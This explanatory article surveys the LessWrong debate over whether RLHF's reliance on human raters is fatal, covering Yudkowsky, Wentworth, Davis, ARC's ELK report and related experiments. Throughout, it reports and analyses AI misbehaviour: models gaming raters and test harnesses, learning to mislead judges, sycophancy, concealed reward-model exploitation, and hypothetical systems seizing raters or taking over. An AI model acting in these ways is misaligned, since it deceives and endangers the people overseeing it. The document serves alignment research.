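# The LessWrong debate over whether RLHF's reliance on human judgement is fatal

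## How human ratings train a model and what could go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it for tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define, such as writing a clear summary or making a robot do a backflip. It became famous in 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. AI companies still use it, alongside newer methods, to turn raw language models into assistants.

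The people who rate outputs make mistakes, and there is a long-running dispute over how much that matters. Much of it has taken place on LessWrong, a forum long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argue that ratings reward work that looks good over work that is good, and that this difference becomes lethal in very capable systems. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, accepts that simple versions may fail but disputes that the whole approach must. Much of the argument concerns details of the training procedure.

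### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and at that stage it can only continue what it is given. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then runs on into scraps of web pages. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. The standard further training has three steps. Developers teach the model to follow instructions by showing it example answers, then fit a second network to human preferences, then train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

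The preferences come from raters, who compare two answers the model wrote to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots, where raters compared video clips one or two seconds long. In some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, but training ran for more hours than anyone could watch, and the raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

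A reward model fills the gap. This is a network trained to predict raters' judgements, which then scores outputs in their place. The usual formula for the prediction is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are the two outputs, r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives them, and P(A over B) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

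Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors are a fairly mild problem because they average out over enough comparisons. They narrow the measured gap between two outputs but leave the better one ahead. Yudkowsky's argument starts from systematic errors, which don't average out. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their choices well has to score the confident answer higher, and more data only reinforces this.

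### Training against the score

In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. r(x, y) is the reward model's score as before, with the prompt now written out. E means the average over many prompts and answers. π is the model in training, treated as a list of probabilities, one for each answer it might give, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage began.

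KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers that the new model writes, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. It equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this movement. Suppose the new model gives a certain answer half the time and the old one gave it 1% of the time. The ratio is 50, and its logarithm is about 3.9, so at β = 0.1 that answer loses about 0.39 points of reward.

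Developers include this deduction, called the KL penalty, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what its raters saw. Lambert lists what happens when optimisation goes wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but reaches wildly wrong answers. In *Lecture 9* of an accompanying course, he says the training run usually looks healthy, with reward still climbing, while outside tests of quality peak and then decline. He regards some of this as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned stand-in, but thinks developers can manage it.

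The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, not accuracy. It penalizes gibberish heavily, because the starting model almost never wrote it, but penalizes a fluent falsehood only lightly if the starting model often wrote falsehoods of that sort. The procedure can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts the raters or because the raters misjudge the work. Larger reward models, more comparisons and a KL penalty all help with mispredicted ratings but do much less about misjudged work, which is what the LessWrong dispute is mostly about.

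### The hand in front of the camera

The 2017 project produced both a success and the best-known case of misjudged work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

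Another robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects (a ball, in LessWrong retellings). Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the rater. The robot didn't need any notion of a rater or a trick to learn this. It only had to happen upon movements that looked like grasping from one angle during training, and the rater's approval made those movements more common.

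OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This simple fix was possible because the researchers could tell that the hand was not holding anything. It is much less clear whether a similar aid exists for raters judging a long proof or a security audit.

### How better judging changes the incentive

An invented example shows how much scores depend on whether the rater catches errors. A model writes engineering reports and a rater scores them out of ten. An honest report, which admits that some tests were inconclusive, scores 6. A polished report with a wrong conclusion scores 9 if the rater misses the flaw and 1 if the rater catches it. If the rater catches the flaw in a share c of cases, the wrong report's average score is 9(1 − c) + c, or 9 − 8c.

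At a catch rate of 30%, the wrong report averages 6.6 and outscores the honest one. Their averages are equal at 37.5%, and above that the honest report scores higher. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 40% would therefore reverse what training rewards, even though the rater would still miss most of the flaws. The threshold depends on how the rater reports a judgement. If the rater only says which report is better, the size of the penalty for getting caught no longer matters, and the honest report needs a catch rate above 50% to be preferred more often.

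The KL penalty changes how far the model moves but not in which direction. The best possible policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model wrote the honest report nine times in ten. At a 30% catch rate and β = 1, the share of wrong reports rises from 10% to about 17%. With a looser penalty, β = 0.2, it rises to about 69%. If β stays at 0.2 but the catch rate is 50%, wrong reports fall below one in a thousand.

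Real training is riskier than this in one respect, because it searches over a huge number of possible reports and can find the kinds of flaw that a rater misses most. A good average catch rate may therefore give little protection. But better tools can raise the catch rate, and so can AI-assisted evaluation, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge well alone.

### What companies train on now

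Few leading models now learn from human comparisons alone. For work that a program can check, developers have added automatic tests, which compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run the code that the model wrote. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, went through a large stage of this training. According to Lambert's summary, the final stage of R1's training combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

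AI models now do much of the comparing, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and an AI model's judgement less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, and those choices train the reward model. In a more recent variation, each prompt has its own checklist, called a rubric. The first item on one rubric, for a prompt that asks for five museum artefacts, is that the answer contains exactly five.

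Replacing human raters with AI graders may not solve the problem of raters' errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, switching to AI graders replaces random errors, which average out, with systematic errors, which a model can learn in training. But the rule comes from ordinary preference data, and it doesn't establish how biased people are when the work is too hard for them to judge. Automatic tests have loopholes too, and Lambert describes current models exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and it can happen without a human rater.

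Human judgement still enters training at many points. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals consider whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help to teach models how to apply the Model Spec, so user approval also affects how models interpret the written rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that the later stages of training aim for the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the models in tests. People also write the constitution, the rubrics and many of the tests.

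The weighting of these sources also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers, whose approval was not training the model, felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement, then began to withdraw the update three days after rolling it out.

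### What "fatal" might mean

To call the reliance on human judgement fatal can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

On the most sweeping reading, any system trained with RLHF ends up pursuing high ratings, or something that correlated with them in training, and never what the ratings were meant to measure. Weak systems would have the same defect but too little power for it to matter much. Good behaviour is poor evidence against this claim, because a system that pursues ratings will also behave well wherever the raters are competent.

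A more limited claim is that RLHF works until systems become too capable for people to judge their outputs. In the invented example, the catch rate starts high and falls below the threshold as the reports get harder to check. Researchers can measure much of this by planting errors, counting how many the raters find, and tracking how the results change as models improve and raters get better tools.

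RLHF might also fail before AI systems can help to repair it. The argument in Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) depends largely on this question of timing. He expects simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble and perhaps prove unworkable, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate and partly because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But he finds it very unclear whether those problems become fatal before or after AI can transform society, including alignment research. If they come after, people could use systems trained by a flawed method to develop a better one. Christiano adds that many of the proposed repairs would still train models on expensive evaluations of their actions, so the failure of plain RLHF would not by itself rule out the broader approach.

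Whether RLHF research did harm is a separate question from whether RLHF works. Critics say that the research made AI more useful and profitable, which sped up dangerous progress, and that it hid problems by training away their visible symptoms. People can believe this and still think RLHF works, since a working method sells products, while others who expect it to fail may welcome the research because it gives people real failures to study. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Christiano's wild guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days, while a commenter under the post thought that ChatGPT, mostly thanks to RLHF, had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment.

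## Yudkowsky and Wentworth on why rating errors could be fatal

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone. Item 20 concerns human ratings. Yudkowsky has in mind a system powerful enough for an enormous feat of engineering, and he would count it as a success if the chance of it killing more than a billion people were less than even. He doesn't think making such a system safe is impossible in principle, but he worries that people must manage it on the first attempt that matters, because failure would leave nobody to try again.

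### Item 20 and the items around it

The argument of item 20 rests on three premises:

1. Raters make systematic errors, which follow patterns that someone could describe and predict.
2. The best predictor of ratings therefore models those errors along with everything else.
3. A system that maximises ratings hard enough will seek out the cases where the errors raise its score.

Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the raters' rewards would kill them.

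Few people dispute that raters err systematically. A reader gave a simple example in a comment on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Wentworth and the LessWrong contributor Eli Tyre. When asked how much they would spend to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say there is no limit. A system that took those answers literally would spend everything on a single patient.

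Errors like this explain why a system might do the wrong thing, but not why everyone would die. Yudkowsky's explanation for that relies on items 18 and 19. Ratings come from a physical process, so a system can raise them by doing good work, by deceiving the raters, or by replacing them with something that always approves. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would choose to kill everyone before they could react and then control its own reward forever, even if it hated no one. In the later edition of the list on the website of his research institute, MIRI, he adds that keeping people alive would use resources the system could put to other uses.

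Items 18 and 19 also mean that perfect ratings would not satisfy Yudkowsky. Even raters who never misjudged what they saw would still see the world through cameras and reports, and he denies that anyone knows a test on webcam images that only safe worlds would pass. He thinks current methods can at best train a system to care about its inputs and rewards, and that any concern for the things behind them would arise by accident.

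Yudkowsky also doesn't expect training to instil the goal it rewards. In item 16 he points to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who don't pursue that goal. Item 20 therefore describes what would happen if a system did maximise ratings, which he doubts it would. He expects disaster either way, so better raters would fix the problem in item 20 without changing his forecast much.

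### Wentworth on approximations

Tyre began the dialogue by asking why a biased reward model should be lethal, since people should lose only some value where it is slightly wrong and keep the rest. Wentworth replied that "bias" is a misleading word, because it suggests data that is nearly right. He said that in many situations ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. An approximation is safe, but only if it is roughly right everywhere, including in the strange situations that a very powerful system could bring about.

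Wentworth's everyday evidence is that people judge even their own happiness badly. Someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues may make up only 30% of their memory of it. A system that optimised remembered enjoyment would have little reason to shorten the queues. He doesn't think such mild optimisation pressure kills anyone, and he compares the result to the modern economy, which has made most people visibly well off without making them especially happy.

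"Everywhere" is probably too strong. Wentworth himself allows larger errors where both the approximation and the true value are very low, since a system has no reason to go there. A commenter who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas raised a more serious exception. Write the score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. Now pick the option with the highest U from an enormous number. If very large values of V are more common than very large values of X, the winner is usually an option that really is good, despite the errors. Another commenter answered that this treats X as noise added to a score that otherwise follows V. Ratings and true value might instead be two different functions that happened to agree on the training examples, and then the largest errors would tend to sit exactly where the score is highest. The first commenter agreed that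 assuming independent errors was the biggest weakness of the result. So a rough approximation can survive heavy optimisation, but only with errors of a fairly convenient kind.

### Understanding what people want and aiming at ratings

Wentworth distinguishes a model's concepts from its goals. He expects a capable model to form a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, because the concept helps it predict the world. It would also form a concept of the process that produces its ratings. He expects training to aim the model at high ratings rather than at happiness, because that earns more reward wherever the two differ.

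Suppose raters misjudge one case in a hundred. A model that optimizes for happiness and one that optimizes for ratings get the same reward on the other ninety-nine, but the second gets more on the misjudged case. Training therefore favors the second model, though Wentworth doesn't estimate how strongly. If misjudged cases are rare or the extra reward is small, training might end before this has much effect.

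A model's behaviour after training depends on how it represents the rating process. If it represents a person looking at snapshots of the world, it might perfect whatever the cameras capture and do anything to everything else. If it represents the actual raters in their building, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. In Wentworth's view, the luckiest case is a model that represents the database of ratings and fills it with approvals, though even that model might go on to build more databases.

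Tyre replied that developers would penalise such behaviour. They could give the model a chance to seize raters in a simulation, and give it a bad rating if it did. Wentworth answered that a model that understands its training would know that real people were watching the simulation and would rate it badly for attacking the simulated raters. It would therefore behave well, and training would reinforce the reasoning that led it to do so. Outside the simulation, the model could seize the real raters, and the same reasoning would favour doing so because nobody would be left to give a bad rating.

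This differs from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. The model Wentworth describes optimizes only for a high rating on its current task, both in training and afterwards, and it accurately represents how ratings are produced. A perfect record in simulation would therefore be weak evidence that such a model was safe.

Wentworth is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what models understand. He reads Yudkowsky as doubting that an AI would form a human-like concept of happiness, and as expecting it to pursue some alien concept instead. Wentworth thinks a model that really aimed at the human concept might turn out all right. Raters' mistakes also matter more in his version, because they let a model get more reward in training by aiming for high ratings than by aiming for happiness. If raters knew everything, both aims would get the same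 reward, and something else, such as which aim is simpler, would determine which one the model learned.

### Tyre's objection that decent motives might form first

Tyre doubted that a finished model would aim only at ratings, because early in training a model does not yet clearly understand its raters. It gets low ratings for stabbing people, shooting them and freezing them, and the easiest lesson may be that attacking people is bad. By the time it understands the raters well enough to aim at their approval, it may already be motivated to avoid attacking people. A model that understands its training also has a reason to protect its motives by behaving in ways that keep training from changing them.

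He noticed that this hope requires the model to generalise by a particular amount. A model that generalised too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still stab them with birch-handled ones. One that generalised too far would learn that the common feature of the penalised acts is the raters' disapproval, and would go back to optimising for ratings.

Wentworth compared these early motives to instincts. He argued that humans act on a mixture of instinct and planning because evolution made them only just intelligent enough to take over the world. Developers may keep training an AI system well past that point, which would leave less room for instinct. He made an exception for a system that crosses the threshold after training, for instance because someone finds a better way to prompt it. Tyre answered that GPT-4 was already fairly general and seemed closer to a collection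 of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner. He was partly persuaded, but expected real systems to surprise everyone.

### Davis on pretraining and the KL penalty

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, discussed item 20 with Wentworth in a comment thread in 2024. They wrote much of it as a dialogue between two characters, the hopeful Simplicia and the gloomy Doomimir. Wentworth, who played Doomimir, warned that he wouldn't necessarily say everything Doomimir said, especially the harsh parts.

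Davis questioned whether training really produces a model of the raters' errors. He drew on Christiano's 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*, which describes two systems that label videos. One predicts what label a person would give. The other connects descriptions to videos directly, much as a person's own brain does. They agree on ordinary videos but may differ on one that shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The system that predicts people may answer "apple", because a person might take the bribe. This system is a forerunner of the human simulator in the Alignment Research Center's later work, a reporter that answers as a human observer would. Davis said that arguments about perfect learning and perfect maximising can't settle which kind of system training produces, because that is a complicated empirical question. He thought language models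 seemed to reason with human concepts rather than about human raters.

Wentworth replied, as Doomimir, that people easily predict the effect of a bribe, and that an AI system that couldn't would lack a very practical skill. He cited the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object, and added that people who worked with RLHF had told him larger models exploited raters' mistakes more. The hand is a documented case, but that robot learned from scratch, and the reports about larger models were hearsay.

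Davis also objected that language models don't maximise ratings hard enough for item 20 to apply. They get most of their abilities from predicting internet text, and the KL penalty limits how far RLHF moves them. Threatening or bribing a rater would be a large departure. He added that reinforcement makes rewarded behaviour more common, which is different from giving a model the goal of being rewarded. As an example, he avoids heroin because he doesn't want to become addicted, even though taking it would reinforce taking it again.

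Wentworth's reply to the first point seems right. Nobody had shown mathematically that a small KL divergence limits anything people care about, and internet text contains a lot of information about what fools people, so pretraining may make raters easier to exploit. People also shouldn't expect threats and bribes from a system that can't carry them out. At a Scout workshop, Wentworth once had to persuade a partner to open a closed fist. Other people's threats and empty promises failed, but he succeeded by making his partner think the exercise had ended. The point about reinforcement is harder to dismiss, because a model can pick up misleading habits without any general aim of pleasing raters.

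### The summarisation experiment

Davis based his confidence in the KL penalty on an experiment at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 comparisons by paid raters. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, 43% of the time.

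The researchers then trained a series of models with KL penalties of different strengths and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were the opposite of the raters' preferences. Davis noticed that the over-optimised summaries favoured triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". He found this encouraging because the penalty prevented the failure and anyone could see it when it did occur. He argued that people can study such problems now, before AI systems are powerful enough to kill anyone.

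Wentworth objected that raters' preferences were also the final measure of quality, so the experiment couldn't reveal cases where the raters were wrong. Stiennon and colleagues did compare raters with researchers, who agreed with them 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. But the researchers may share the raters' blind spots. Wentworth listed errors that could pass unnoticed for years, such as those in detailed citations that nobody has time to look up, or in advice whose harm appears decades later, as it did with leaded petrol. To detect such errors, researchers need a better measure of quality than the ratings used in training.

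### Tolerance of wrong labels

Davis also asked why bad ratings should be lethal when neural networks tolerate bad labels so well. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

A defender of item 20 in the thread relied on that proviso, arguing that where raters usually give the wrong answer, it becomes the most common label and the network will learn it. In an experiment with deliberately skewed labels, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when one wrong label became as common as the correct one. A critic replied that the network had tolerated many predictable errors before that point, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any predictable error does serious damage. Both are right about the digits. The label-noise results are reassuring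 where raters are usually right, but the dispute over RLHF is mostly about work where they may not be.

The two sides also read an OpenAI experiment on weak supervision differently. Researchers trained strong models on a weaker model's labels, then compared their answers with the correct ones. By the defender's rough estimate for one set of language tasks, the strong model was wrong on about 34% of questions, including 28% where it agreed with its supervisor's mistake. Other commenters pointed out that the strong model would have made some of those mistakes anyway, and that models with more computing power agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But one of them added that strong models copied errors heavily when the errors were easy to predict, the kind Yudkowsky describes.

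### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of test Wentworth had asked for, comparing people's judgements with correct answers. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences.

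| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

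The study is now much less convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passages. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens, which in about 86–88% of cases did not include the information needed to answer. It could therefore learn to give convincing answers, but hardly correct ones. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, had Anthropic's Fable 5 search the code, and it also found shortened inputs.

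Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model that could read whole passages and reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the cut passages. They repeated only one of the three settings and not the human study. The original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but hadn't mentioned it in their paper.

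The original study is now poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the two experiments are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the grader can check the answers. A reward model without the passage can reward only persuasiveness, and training with it produced persuasion, while training with the passage available produced correct answers. This supports both Wentworth's account of the incentive and Davis's view that the incentive's effect depends on the details of training.

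Neither experiment shows what a model aims at. A model might argue confidently for wrong answers because training rewarded confident argument, without representing a rater at all. The current models that exploit test harnesses could also be acting from trained habit. One way to distinguish habit from aiming at ratings would be to give a trained model reliable information about a new grader with different weaknesses. A model with fixed habits would behave as before, while one that aims at ratings would start exploiting the new weaknesses.

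In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and hide that it did so, then had four teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and provides a public copy of the model on which other researchers can test their auditing methods. The experiment shows that a language model can exploit known grading errors and conceal that it is doing so. Because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, the result is not evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would produce the same behaviour.

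## ARC's report on judging a model that knows more than its judge

Raters' mistakes would matter much less if a rater could ask the model what had really happened and get a true answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a model to give one. The problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to get a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Their main example is a security system that shares RLHF's weak point, because it chooses actions by how good the results look to people.

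### The vault

An AI system runs a building that guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't work out how to operate them against a skilled thief. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these forecast videos to train a reward model. A planner then searches for the actions whose forecast video the reward model scores highest.

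Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The planner may find a sequence that stops the thief, or one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, which would look just as good on video. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might get round them all and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system.

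The owner could also use the predictor's internal calculations. The predictor can correctly forecast that a hacked camera will show a diamond only if these calculations somehow represent the hacking. Christiano and colleagues would add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were truthful, the owner could reject every plan that fools the camera without understanding how the plans work.

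### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. Developers let a weak AI run the vault so that people can follow everything it does, including some clumsy tampering. They then reward the reporter for matching people's answers, and hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, but described two very different reporters that would both pass the training.

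The direct translator answers from the predictor's own information about the world. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer even when the person would be mistaken. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

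| What happens | What the camera shows | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a crude fake picture | An obvious fake | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | The diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

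The two reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so they get the same training score, and adding more cases like these wouldn't distinguish them. The fourth case would, but people who label it from the video will answer "yes", which rewards the human simulator. This is the same incentive Wentworth described for misjudged ratings. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains without them. Unlike the raters in Yudkowsky's item 20, these raters can label every training example correctly and still end up with a reporter that misleads them later.

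### A builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas for fixing this with a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a bad reporter, and the builder either finds a flaw in the description or proposes something new. To win, the breaker must describe a reporter that understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely. In the usual test case, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose links record how each one depends on others. Real neural networks are messier, but failing in this simple case is enough to defeat a strategy.

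ARC chose such a hard standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to find another. A researcher playing the game can also reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

The early rounds are about getting better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a patient observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter passes training, but it will miss an attack that depends on physics no person knows.

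In AI-assisted evaluation, AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be capable and honest. The breaker replies that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain to people why they fold that way. If the same holds for the vault, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power gets a predictor that understands things its judges don't, even with their assistants' help. Christiano and colleagues therefore believed that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, wouldn't solve ELK in the worst case even if everything else about them worked.

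### Making the bad reporter expensive

Another group of strategies leaves the labels alone and penalises some feature of the human simulator. Training then minimises

errors on the training questions + λ × complexity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two reporters make equally few errors, so training should prefer the simpler one. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a translation for each concept, so the penalty seems to favour the truthful reporter.

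The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the people it simulates, but the direct translator may need longer translations as the predictor's model of the world grows more detailed. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 100 units, and the direct translator has one unit of complexity for every million variables in the predictor. Above 100 million variables, the penalty favours the human simulator. Mistakes in the labels would add to the human simulator's advantage.

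A penalty on computation time holds up better. To answer even one question, the human simulator must make every inference a person would make from the video. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, which may save more computation as the predictor grows. The breaker has to suppose that the training questions need only fairly easy reasoning, so that the human simulator would stay fast however large the predictor became. Adding very hard questions may not help, since it could be that neither reporter could answer a question that depends on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the others, and they couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the strategy work.

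### The prize competition

ARC offered prizes for new proposals in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC published further counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

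One popular proposal, which earned only honourable mentions, was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The same video could come from a world in which the diamond is safe or one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter can also earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and answers as if that world were real. If the video leaves a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe, this reporter answers "yes" about 90% of the time, whatever has happened to the diamond.

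A prize-winning idea resembles Tyre's hope that decent motives might form early and last. Developers would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Translation is easy for a simple predictor, so the first reporter might be a direct translator. Each later reporter would then need only a small update, which should be simpler than switching to imitating people. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that models that learn honesty early will keep it. Its counterexample is a predictor that begins to represent the world in a fundamentally new way. The reporter then needs a whole new set of translations at once, and imitating people may be the simpler addition. The reporter would probably end up truthful about some facts and not about others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

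### How much the report claims

Christiano and colleagues claimed that every strategy they knew of failed in the worst case. They wrote that it isn't obvious whether ordinary training would produce a human simulator or a different reporter. They were also unsure whether the problem contains a fundamental obstacle or just a string of technical difficulties with particular methods. Christiano gave roughly even odds that a solution exists for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

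The report considerably strengthens one part of Wentworth's case. A model's perfect record on questions people can check doesn't settle how it will answer questions they can't, and neither careful labels nor a simple penalty is guaranteed to settle it. The report gives much less support to his expectation that training will favour a model of the raters, because the counterexamples often depend on the predictor's size and design, which the breaker is free to choose. The report doesn't weaken Davis's view that this is an empirical question.

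### Experiments on knowledge that models withhold

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as sensible philosophy that was hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models. Researchers have since partly got around this difficulty by building models that withhold information the researchers already know.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One family wrote replies that suited a female user, yet denied knowing the user's gender when asked. An AI auditor tried to discover the secret with various techniques. In the most effective ones, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret.

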